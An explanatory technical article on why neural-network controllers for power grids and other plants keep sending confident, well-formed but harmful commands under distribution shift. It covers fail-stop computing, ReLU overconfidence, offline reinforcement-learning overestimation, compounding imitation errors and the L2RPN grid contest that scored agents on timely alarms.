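# Why learned controllers fail by confident wrong action rather than by going silent

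## Two ways for a controller to fail: stopping and acting wrongly

A controller is a program, device or person that keeps a machine or process in a wanted state by measuring it and sending it commands. A household thermostat is a simple example. Engineers call the controlled machine or process the plant, whether it is a furnace, a vehicle or a transmission grid. In a learned controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands comes from training on data or simulated experience instead of being written by an engineer, and it usually takes the form of a neural network. In conditions that their training did not contain, learned controllers typically keep sending commands of normal form instead of stopping, and some of those commands do harm. Engineers have three main remedies. They can let the controller decline to act, hand over to something simpler when the controller's uncertainty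 rises, or limit it to cautious commands from the start.

### The control loop and the learned rule

Control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the plant, the policy (the function that maps measurements to a command) produces a command, the plant changes, and the sensors measure again. In a grid, the measurements include the power flowing on each line, and a command might open a switch or charge a battery. Thomas (2020), in slides on hazard analysis, adds the controller's beliefs about the plant to this loop. His example is a pilot who gives an ordinary nose-up command at low airspeed because of a false belief that thrust is rising or that the automation will soon add it.

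Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce a policy. A program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that commands leading to more total reward become more likely. For a grid, the reward might fall with every overloaded line. This process fits the policy to the situations that occur in training and doesn't score it on any others.

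Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions in use, and an input unlike those seen in training is out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a policy was trained on several years of grid data with every line in service, and a storm then takes out two lines at once. Some of the uncertainty that day is due to chance, such as whether the wind will gust in the next five minutes. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. Uncertainty about how power reroutes with those two lines gone is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and training on such outages would have removed it. Epistemic uncertainty is present whether or not any number inside the controller reflects it, and the network still returns a definite command because of how networks extrapolate.

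### Computers that fail by stopping

Computer scientists worked out in the early 1980s what it would take for a machine to fail by stopping. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. They illustrated it with a process control system. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), split the definition into three properties:

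1. The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
2. Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
3. Part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable, so that another processor can carry on the task.

Schneider points out that real processors have none of these properties, and no finite amount of hardware can guarantee them, since enough simultaneous faults would disable whatever does the checking. His design approximates them and tolerates up to *k* faults. It runs one program on *k* + 1 processors and keeps 2*k* + 1 copies of the protected storage, so tolerating one fault requires two copies of the program and three of the storage. Whenever the program writes a result, the storage processes compare the requests they have received. If the requests differ or one is missing, they signal a halt and set a flag that any other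 processor can read.

This comparison detects a processor that has departed from its program, but not an error in the program itself. Schneider's proof relies on healthy processors making identical requests because they run the same program, so two copies of a badly trained policy, given the same measurements, would produce the same bad command. The hardware has done what the program required, so no fault has occurred in Schneider's sense, and even a perfect fail-stop computer would pass the command on to the plant.

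Fail-silence is a weaker guarantee. Powell (1991), in *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems*, describes a fail-silent node as one that either works to its specification or stops; the definition does not require that anyone else can tell it has stopped. Byzantine, or arbitrary, failure is the least restricted kind. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city try to agree on a plan by messenger. Some are traitors and may do anything, including telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat. With ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

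Silence is much easier to handle than a false message. A time-out reveals a missing message, and in the scheme of Lamport and colleagues, a lieutenant who receives no order follows a default order to retreat. Handling false messages requires rounds of cross-checking and extra machines. According to Powell, *K* + 1 replicas can tolerate *K* failures if nodes fail silently, but 3*K* + 1 are necessary if they can fail in any way, so tolerating a single failure takes four machines instead of two. Lamport and colleagues concluded that designers who need extremely high reliability cannot assume that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. Wensley, Lamport, Goldberg and colleagues had already taken that view in *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978). They made no assumptions about how units would fail and distinguished only failed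 units from working ones, because faults in the integrated circuits of the day had become too complex and subtle to list.

A policy facing distribution shift fits none of these categories neatly. As in Byzantine failure, its output can be well formed and wrong. But the computer is working correctly and every recipient gets the same wrong command, so recipients can't detect the error by comparing what they received. Lamport and colleagues noted a similar limit for sensors. If a faulty input device supplies meaningless values, their method ensures only that all processors use the same meaningless value. We can call the policy's failure active, meaning that the controller keeps sending well-formed commands that harm the plant.

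Safety engineers reach a similar division by starting from the system being controlled. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) has since extended to frontier AI models. The handbook lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller does not provide it, provides it, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. With an airliner's automatic brakes, for example, failing to brake after landing is a hazard, and so is braking during a normal takeoff. The braking command may be identical in both situations, so whether it is safe depends on the context.

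### Why a watchdog misses a wrong command

The standard guard against a stopped program is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that resets the computer unless the program restarts the count in time. *Watchdog*, a University of Manchester course page on the COMP15212 Wiki, says that a watchdog "only comes into effect when something doesn't happen". *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, in In Compliance Magazine, notes that the basic version detects only a complete hang. Better designs require every task in the program to report before the count restarts, so a single stopped task triggers a reset even if the others are still running.

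The watchdog checks whether code has run, but not what it computed. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, warned that a steady series of pulses doesn't always mean the program is running correctly. The pulses are particularly weak evidence of this when the program is a neural network. A standard feedforward network performs the same arithmetic on a strange input as on a familiar one, so the pulse arrives on time in both cases.

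An engineer can add a check that each command lies within the permitted range. This stops a corrupted value, such as an order for 5,000 MW from a 50 MW battery, but not an order for 50 MW in the wrong direction. *Runtime semantic security analysis to detect and mitigate control-related attacks*, by Lin, Slagell and Kalbarczyk, addresses the same problem in sabotage, where attackers send a grid harmful commands in a legitimate format. Their detector has to estimate what a command would do by running a power-flow analysis, which calculates how electricity would flow through the network. The grid responds to a command in the same way whether it comes from an attacker or a badly trained controller, so in both cases the checker needs the state of the plant and a model of its response to tell a harmful command from a good one.

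### An overloaded line

A transmission line with a limit of 100 MW illustrates the difference between stopping and acting wrongly. Without the battery nearby, the line would carry 110 MW. The battery can raise or lower that flow by up to 50 MW, depending on whether it charges or discharges.

| Command to the battery | Flow on the line | Excess over the limit | Distance from 60 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
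| 50 MW in the right direction | 60 MW | none | 0 MW |
| None | 110 MW | 10 MW | 50 MW |
| 50 MW in the wrong direction | 160 MW | 60 MW | 100 MW |

A heartbeat monitor and a range check would both accept the command that produces 160 MW. They would raise an alarm only if the controller went silent, which would produce 110 MW.

Suppose a controller can shift some quantity by any amount between −*U* and *U*, and let *u*\* be the best shift. A silent controller misses the best result by |*u*\*|, which is at most *U*. The worst possible command pushes with full force in the wrong direction and misses by *U* + |*u*\*|, which is at most 2*U*. The second miss is 1 + *U*/|*u*\*| times the first, a ratio that is never below two and grows as the best shift gets smaller. If the operator in the example wanted only to bring the line down to its limit, the best shift would be 10 MW, so silence would miss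 by 10 MW and the full wrong command by 60 MW.

Many wrong commands are better than none. In the table, a shift of 25 MW in the right direction is only half of what the operator wanted, but it still brings the line to a safe 85 MW. Measured by distance from 60 MW, a command does worse than silence only if it pushes in the wrong direction or goes more than twice as far as it should. How often a controller can be wrong and still do better than silence depends on the measure. Suppose it always sends 50 MW and picks the wrong direction with probability *p*. Its average distance from 60 MW is 100*p*, which is better than silence if *p* is below one half. Its average excess over the limit is 60*p*, which is better than silence only if *p* is below one sixth.

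The example is much simplified. Damage seldom rises in proportion to the error. The heat in a wire grows with the square of the current, so at constant voltage 110 MW produces 1.21 times the heat of 100 MW, and 160 MW produces 2.56 times. Protective relays, which disconnect an overloaded line, add a threshold. A common rule is that they must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's rating. Under that rule, operators have some time to respond at 110 MW, but at 160 MW the relays may disconnect the line and shift its load onto neighbouring lines. A real grid also has many lines, and a command that relieves one can overload another.

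The example also leaves out time. In a working loop the sensors report 160 MW a moment later, and a controller that had only misjudged the amount could correct itself, but one that has the direction wrong pushes the wrong way again. Errors can then accumulate, at a rate that depends on the plant. Suppose a deviation carries over from each step to the next, multiplied by a factor *a*. If *a* is one half, old errors fade, and the bounds on the deviation settle at 2*U* for silence and 4*U* for persistent wrong commands. If *a* is 1.2, the plant is unstable without control, and after ten steps the bounds are about 26*U* and 52*U*. The ratio is still two, but a drone would probably have hit the ground in either case, so stopping is not a safe option for such plants.

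The effect of silence on a grid also depends on what the equipment does when commands stop. If the battery drops to zero output, the line carries 110 MW. If the battery holds its last setting, and that setting pushes 50 MW the wrong way under current conditions, the line carries 160 MW without any new command. Power keeps flowing through the switches and set-points as the last command left them, so the do-nothing action, which leaves present settings unchanged, is also a command with consequences.

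### Three claims to test separately

The statement that a learned controller fails by confident wrong action contains three claims, and a study can establish one without the others.

1. **The controller kept acting.** A record of its commands is enough to settle this.
2. **Its actions did harm.** This takes a comparison with what the plant would have done under the do-nothing action or a competent controller. A reading of 160 MW proves nothing alone, since the line might have carried 210 MW without the battery.
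3. **Its own confidence stayed high.** This requires a measure of confidence from the time of the decision, such as the probability the policy gave to its chosen command, or the agreement among several separately trained networks.

The first claim does not imply the third, because a command can look decisive even when the controller is unsure. A policy that always sends the likelier of two commands sends the same 50 MW whether it gave that command a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent. Leveson and Thomas similarly want hazard analysts to record an unsafe action separately from its possible causes. For example, "the autobrake brakes during takeoff" describes an unsafe action, and a possible cause is that the autobrake misidentified the takeoff as a landing.

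The third claim bears most directly on the remedies. A simple confidence threshold can trigger a handover to something else in time only if the controller's confidence falls when it goes wrong. Confidence is useful here only so far as it is calibrated, meaning that commands sent with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. Calibration measured under training conditions may not hold after those conditions change. Some controllers compute no measure of confidence, so nobody can test the third claim on them until someone adds one.

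## Why a trained policy always returns an action

A learned controller keeps acting in strange conditions mainly because engineers build its network to turn every set of measurements into a command. Other factors, including what the training rewarded and how the network extrapolates, determine whether that command does harm and whether the controller's confidence stays high.

### A command for every input

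A neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. It turns any list of ordinary numbers of the right length into another list of numbers. A last step converts that list into a command, and none of the usual last steps has an output that means "I do not know".

When the policy chooses from a fixed set of options, such as which of several switches to open, the network computes a score for each one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, dividing exp(*f*) for an option with score *f* by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The policy then either draws an option at random with those probabilities or takes the one with the highest score (the argmax). Both methods return one of the options, even if all the scores are nearly equal.

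Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of −98 and −99. If the scores measured how promising each option was, the second pair would mean that both options were terrible, but the probabilities would not show it.

For a continuous command, such as a battery's output, engineers often pass the network's final number *z* through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They then multiply the result by the largest permitted command *U*, so the policy sends *U* tanh(*z*). Engineers like this method because the command always stays within the permitted range, but for the same reason a range check on the command will never raise an alarm. The policy can output zero, but zero is an ordinary command like any other value in the range.

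An engineer can add "abstain" to the set of actions. Softmax gives it a probability like every other action, and the policy selects it only where training has raised its score above the rest.

### Training seldom rewards abstaining

A policy can learn to abstain only if abstaining is possible during training and sometimes earns more reward than acting. Many training set-ups meet neither condition. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the policy learns from recorded pairs of situations and expert actions. If the records include only the switches an operator threw, and not the times the operator called a colleague for advice, the policy has no examples of abstaining to copy. In reinforcement learning, if the simulator has no fallback controller (the simpler controller or person who would take over), the policy cannot hand over control.

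Grid policies usually have a do-nothing action, and they may learn to use it often because leaving the settings alone earns good reward on a calm day. This trains them to do nothing when a state resembles a calm one, not when it is unfamiliar.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) showed the effect of the training target with image classifiers. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With probability *p* of being right, the average reward for naming a class is 5*p* − 4, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is below 0.8. The paper compared a standard classifier with a network trained to predict the reward for every option, including abstaining. The two got about the same reward on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often, while the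 standard classifier never abstained and got much less reward. Every image in the standard classifier's training data had a class as the right answer, so abstaining was never correct during its training.

The experiment classified images rather than controlling a plant, but the same reason would apply to any policy that copies an operator who never abstained. As a benchmark, Kang and colleagues recalibrated an ordinary classifier's probabilities on the strange images and had it abstain below the best threshold. This version abstained more as the images grew stranger, so the probabilities contained useful information about the classifier's uncertainty that the standard way of choosing an answer did not use. However, the recalibration required labelled examples of the strange images, and an operator will rarely have such examples of new conditions before they occur.

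### Confidence far from the data

A controller's activation function partly determines whether its probabilities fall at all in strange conditions. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any pattern of units switched on and off, the network reduces to a single linear formula plus a constant. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

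Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove that confidence approaches one in almost every direction. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing factor α moves it outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. There, every score is a straight-line function of α, so the option with the largest slope gains an ever-growing lead, which softmax turns into a probability that approaches one.

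The network's scores in each region are *Vx* + *a*, where *V* is a matrix with one row per option. If no region's *V* has two identical rows, then for almost every *x* and any small ε, multiplying *x* by some factor α gives one option a probability of at least 1 − ε. "Almost every" leaves out the rare directions in which two options tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it unless its output were constant. The result covers convolutional and residual networks as well as simple ones, but not networks with tanh in their hidden layers, where internal signals can't exceed one and the scores stop growing.

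Suppose a policy gives two options scores of 2*t* and *t* at distance *t* along some ray. The probability of the first option is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which approaches 1 as *t* grows. Similarly, if a continuous policy's final number *z* equals *t* along the same ray, its command to a 50 MW battery is 50 tanh(*t*) MW, which approaches 50 MW.

| Distance *t* | Scores | Probability of the first option | tanh(*t*) | Battery command |
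|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 38.1 MW |
| 3 | 6 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 49.8 MW |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 50.0 MW |

In a ReLU network, *z* also becomes linear as the input moves far enough in one direction, so unless the slope is zero, the battery goes to full charge or full discharge. Which one depends on the slope in the outermost region, where there may have been no training data. On the overloaded power line described earlier, full output in the wrong direction put 160 MW on a line built for 100 MW. But a policy that returns only a tanh value gives no probability with it, so full output is evidence of an extreme command, not of high confidence.

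Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by generating images of random noise and brightening them until a network was 99.9 percent confident of some class. The median brightening factor needed was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to calibrate a classifier, only means that the input must be scaled up further to reach the same confidence. If the constant is 10, the first option in the table reaches 0.99995 at *t* = 100 instead of *t* = 10.

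The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but image brightness and sensor readings have maximum values, and engineers often clip readings before they reach the network. Clipping may not help much. When Hein and colleagues cut the brightened noise images back to the valid range, their normally trained networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence to at least 98.7 percent of them. In the table, too, most of the rise has happened by *t* = 3. The distance at which a real controller's confidence saturates depends on its slopes and has to be measured on that controller.

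A plant more often sends one strange reading than a whole vector of them. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) adapts the proof to this case. When a single input grows and the others stay fixed, the probability of one class still approaches one, provided that the growing input affects every score and affects no two of them equally. The paper also states that ensembles (several separately trained networks whose answers the engineer compares) have a related weakness, because their measured uncertainty levels off as the input becomes more extreme. For example, suppose that three of five networks become certain that the battery should charge and two become certain that it should discharge. A more extreme reading changes none of the five answers, so the disagreement stops growing. If all five had become certain that the battery should charge, there would be no disagreement to detect.

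High confidence far from the training data is a property of this family of networks, not of learning in general. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on closeness to stored training points, produce nearly equal probabilities far from all of those points. If a policy were built this way, its probabilities would correctly reflect its uncertainty, but its argmax would still send a command.

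### Actions that look better than they are

Many policies choose actions by estimated value. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that a learner expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available in that state, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high, and that the next update copies the error into the estimates for earlier states.

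The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. With ten actions, the average of the largest is 0.998, close to the maximum error of 1. Now suppose every state has two actions with new errors of this kind, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The bias *B* then settles where *B* = 0.9(*B* + 0.5), which gives *B* = 4.5, nine times the original 0.5.

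A policy that learns by trial can try an action it overrates, receive a disappointing reward, and lower its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because the program learns only from a fixed record of past operation. The approach is attractive for power grids and chemical plants, where nobody wants a half-trained policy to experiment on running equipment. But competent operators seldom give rash commands, so their records contain little data on them. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this to epistemic uncertainty, because estimates for unfamiliar actions have larger errors, which the updates turn into consistent overestimation. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the highest estimate often falls on an action outside the data. In process control, engineers usually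 minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so the same error makes the estimated cost of untried controls too low, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes.

Overestimating the values of actions missing from the data can greatly reduce performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a comparison in which a method that takes the maximum estimated value without correction reached 24.7 percent, while two methods that hold down the values of untried actions stayed near 92 percent. The survey attributes the gap to these overestimates, which compounded over 200 rounds of updating.

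ReLU networks make this problem worse because they extrapolate in straight lines. A value network takes the action as an input, and beyond the range of recorded actions its estimate tends to continue the trend it had at the edge. If the records of a 50 MW battery stop at 30 MW and the estimated value is still rising there, it will probably keep rising to 50 MW, and the policy will choose 50 MW. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found this pattern in its datasets. The recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the limit of the feasible range. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did not prevent this.

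A policy can therefore reach full actuation in two separate ways, through an unfamiliar state or through an untried action. In the second case, the action's estimated value, an obvious warning signal, also becomes misleading. The policy selects an overrated action because that estimate is high, so anyone who reads it as a measure of confidence will be most reassured when the error is largest.

### Errors that compound in the loop

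Unlike an image classifier's mistake, which has no effect on the next picture, a controller's mistake changes the plant and therefore the measurements the controller receives next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm this can do when a policy learns by copying an expert.

Their bound assumes a task of *T* steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. It also assumes that the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of cases, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Under these assumptions,

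*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε,

where *J*(π) is the policy's expected total cost and *J*(π\*) is the expert's. The reasoning is short. Until the first disagreement, the policy is in the same states as the expert and sends the same commands, so it incurs no extra cost. The chance of any disagreement in *T* steps is at most *T*ε. After one, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training guarantees nothing, and the remaining steps can cost at most *T* in total. Multiplying the two gives *T*²ε.

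A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 actions a day. If it chooses a different action from the expert once in a thousand cases, the upper bound on the extra loss is about 83, out of a possible 288. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected extra loss would be at most 0.29.

This is an upper bound, and many tasks stay well below it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach quadratic growth, but also give a better bound of *uT*ε. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over, and ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. If the expert can always restore the plant within a few steps, *u* is small. With *u* = 5, the grid controller's bound falls from 83 to 1.4. To get a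 low error rate in the states the policy visits, their method, DAgger, runs the learned policy, records what the expert would do in every state it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged data. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator also encounters the states its own mistakes lead to, so the quadratic bound doesn't describe it, but it runs into trouble when the real plant differs from the simulator.

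Ross and Bagnell's bound treats each command as either the same as the expert's or different. That suits switches better than set-points, because a policy copying a set-point of 31.2 MW will almost never match it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous commands the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a plant where disturbances die out on their own. They describe the growth as at most polynomial for discrete choices, and cite work by Foster and colleagues in which the right training loss removes it in some situations.

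Copying an expert can destabilise a stable system. In the earlier example, half of any deviation *x* carries over to the next step. If the command *u* is added to it, the next deviation is 0.5*x* + *u*. The expert holds the plant at *x* = 0 and always sends *u* = 0, so any policy of the form *u* = *kx* matches the expert's records perfectly. If training happens to produce *k* = 0.7, the next deviation is 1.2*x*, and a small disturbance grows about sixfold in ten steps, whereas with no command it would shrink to about a thousandth of its size.

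The actual proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Sending zero would keep either plant stable but would imitate the expert poorly, and any smooth policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two plants unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a plant built to be difficult in this way. Zero commands and random commands both led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy tested. This result directly supports the claim of harm because it compares the policies with doing nothing, although the plant was designed to produce the effect.

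The result applies only to smooth policies that act on the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on that state, and it fails if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two practices already common in robot learning avoid the exponential growth, each in a different kind of plant. In a stable plant, the policy can issue a short sequence of commands before it reads the measurements again, which gives a bad feedback rule fewer chances to amplify a deviation. In a plant that needs constant correction, engineers can add noise to the expert's commands while recording, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. In simulated robots, the noise improved the learned policies about as much as methods that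 consult the expert repeatedly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, similarly argues that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in the loop, and that engineers should look for the cause of a failure in the coverage of the data and other training choices before they blame imitation itself.

None of these results measures confidence. Compounding errors explain how a controller that makes few mistakes under normal conditions can steer itself into unfamiliar ones. Its probabilities there depend on how the network extrapolates, and there is evidence against the idea that confidence keeps rising.

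### Outputs that drift towards the average

Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs often become less extreme and move toward a single constant answer as inputs grow less familiar. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by how well a small trained classifier could tell them from familiar ones.

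The constant was usually close to the "optimal constant solution", the answer that would score best on the training data if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average of the training answers. A network trained to output both a mean and a spread reverts to the overall mean and a wide spread.

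Signals from unfamiliar inputs fade as they pass through a trained network. The weights in the later layers respond mainly to the few directions that familiar inputs excite. An unfamiliar input's signal points partly in other directions, so each layer passes on less of it. The network also adds biases, numbers that are the same for every input, and these largely determine the output once the signal has faded. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output for a signal of zero in a late layer, it came close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved, for a simplified kind of deep ReLU network, that signals outside a very narrow set of directions must shrink in this way.

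There are exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake, produced larger internal signals and moved the outputs away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same, although blurring those photographs had the expected effect. The network was estimating age, and its estimates rose as the speckle increased, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Similarly, if a policy has learned to respond to rapid swings in voltage, a noisy sensor might cause a strong and wrong response.

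A controller that reverted to the constant would still send a command. If a battery policy were trained with squared error on records in which the operator pushed 50 MW one way in 80 percent of cases and 50 MW the other way in the rest, its constant would be the average, 30 MW in the more common direction. On the overloaded line from earlier, that command would bring the flow down from 110 MW to 80 MW if the more common direction was right that day, and raise it to 140 MW if it was wrong. A policy that chose between the two commands by argmax would revert to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so it would always send the full 50 MW in the more common direction. An average can also be worse than any of the actions it combines. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, their average steering angle leads straight into the obstacle.

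When a network outputs a distribution over commands, a wide spread correctly indicates uncertainty, but a controller that samples at random from that distribution will send more erratic commands as the uncertainty rises. Engineers can make use of a network's reversion to a constant answer by designing the training loss so that this answer is a cautious one.

### Which account applies to a controller

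Ever-rising confidence and reversion to a constant are compatible because they describe responses to different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues fix the input's direction and let its size grow. Kang and colleagues mostly change the pattern while keeping the size within normal limits, and their theory explicitly bounds the size. One network can show both behaviors. Suppose that in an unfamiliar direction the network passes on only a tenth of the usual signal, so the first option's lead in the earlier example is 0.1*t* instead of *t*. At *t* = 1 that option's probability is 0.52, close to an even split and consistent with reversion. At *t* = 100 it is 0.99995, as the theorem by Hein and colleagues requires.

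Their own measurements show partial reversion. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on familiar test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on noise. For the house numbers and noise, a network with no information about which of the ten classes was right should have had a confidence near 0.10. The smaller drop might help separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones across a large batch, while leaving many individual decisions above any threshold an engineer would be likely to set.

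Rising confidence is the more likely danger when a few readings go far beyond their training range, for example after a sensor fault or a severe overload, and engineers haven't clipped the inputs. Reversion is more plausible for a policy that works from camera images, where fog or unusual light changes the pattern of brightness but not its range. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to inputs with many dimensions, so it may not hold for a drone whose controller takes only a dozen numbers as input. A power grid policy could face both conditions at once, since losing two lines changes the pattern of flows across thousands of readings and pushes some of them to extremes.

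This difference determines whether a confidence threshold can catch the failure. Under reversion, a classifier-like policy keeps acting while its stated confidence falls, and a monitor can detect the drop. If a reading lies far out along a ray, the policy's confidence rises as it keeps acting, so the same monitor would not flag a problem.

Kang and colleagues tested no controllers, and they list imitation learning, Q-learning and policy-gradient methods (which adjust a policy's probabilities directly) as subjects for future work. The finding that the highest-valued actions sit at the edge of the feasible range is closer to control and is evidence for straight-line extrapolation, but it concerns untried actions in a value network, not unfamiliar states of a plant. An engineer with access to a policy can test it directly by scaling up recorded measurements in steps, then recombining readings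 within their normal ranges, and plotting the policy's highest probability in each case.

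## Simulation experiments on power grids

In a simulator, researchers can cut a power line, falsify a reading or black out a whole region without real damage, so they can run trained grid policies until the policies fail. In one public contest, the organisers also scored controllers on whether they gave warning before a failure. This is about as close as grid research has come to testing a controller's confidence.

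### The Grid2Op task

RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests in 2019 and provides their simulator, Grid2Op, as open-source software. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes each run as a sequence of grid states five minutes apart. At every step, the agent (the field's usual term for a controller) observes the grid and chooses an action. It can disconnect or reconnect a line. It can also split a substation into two junctions by moving some of the equipment to a second busbar, the conductor that joins lines, generators and loads. Finally, it can change the output of power plants, which is called redispatch. Switching costs almost nothing, but redispatch is expensive because producers have to change their plans.

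Power spreads over the available lines according to physics, so operators cannot send it from a chosen plant to a chosen customer, and switching one line changes the flow on others. Under the rules of the 2021 contest, a line that stays overloaded for three steps, or about 15 minutes, disconnects automatically. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. The run ends when the grid no longer meets all demand.

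Researchers usually report how many steps or days an agent survived. That number depends on how severe the conditions were as well as on the agent's decisions, so a short run does not by itself show that the agent's commands did harm.

### A contest that rewarded warnings

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and results of the 2021 contest "L2RPN with trust", which attracted 100 participants. Agents had to run part of a standard test grid through 24 simulated weeks. A simulated opponent cut one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours, and tended to choose heavily loaded lines. The agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. They could simulate an action on the current state before sending it, but could not see future demand or attacks.

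An agent with little confidence in its next actions was supposed to send an alarm to an imagined human operator and name one of three areas of the grid. An alarm was valid if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35. The organisers judged that a later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one would not be specific enough.

To prevent constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but only about ten a week in the long run.

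A week without a blackout earned 100 alarm points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. For a blackout with a valid alarm *m* minutes ahead, the published formula is

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. Alarm points made up 30 percent of the final score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

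| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one alarm in the budget | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |

Each agent failed eight weeks, seven of which were the same across agents. The fifth-placed entry had a negative alarm score, so warning of even half the blackouts was a good result in this contest.

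The agents sent alarms before the other seven blackouts too, but at the wrong time. In six, the best-timed alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, and in the seventh it came 75 minutes before. Marot and colleagues note that the late alarms often followed a strong attack on a high-voltage line, after which the agent could not keep the grid running long enough. The winner's three blackouts without any alarm all happened within the first 14 hours of a week.

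Agents were worse at naming the area. The scores listed for individual blackouts fit a version of the formula that squares the timing fraction, which gives an alarm 20 minutes ahead 64 points for the right area instead of 40. If the organisers used that version, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area. Marot and colleagues also conclude that the agents were not selective enough about the time and place of failure, and that neither was yet trustworthy.

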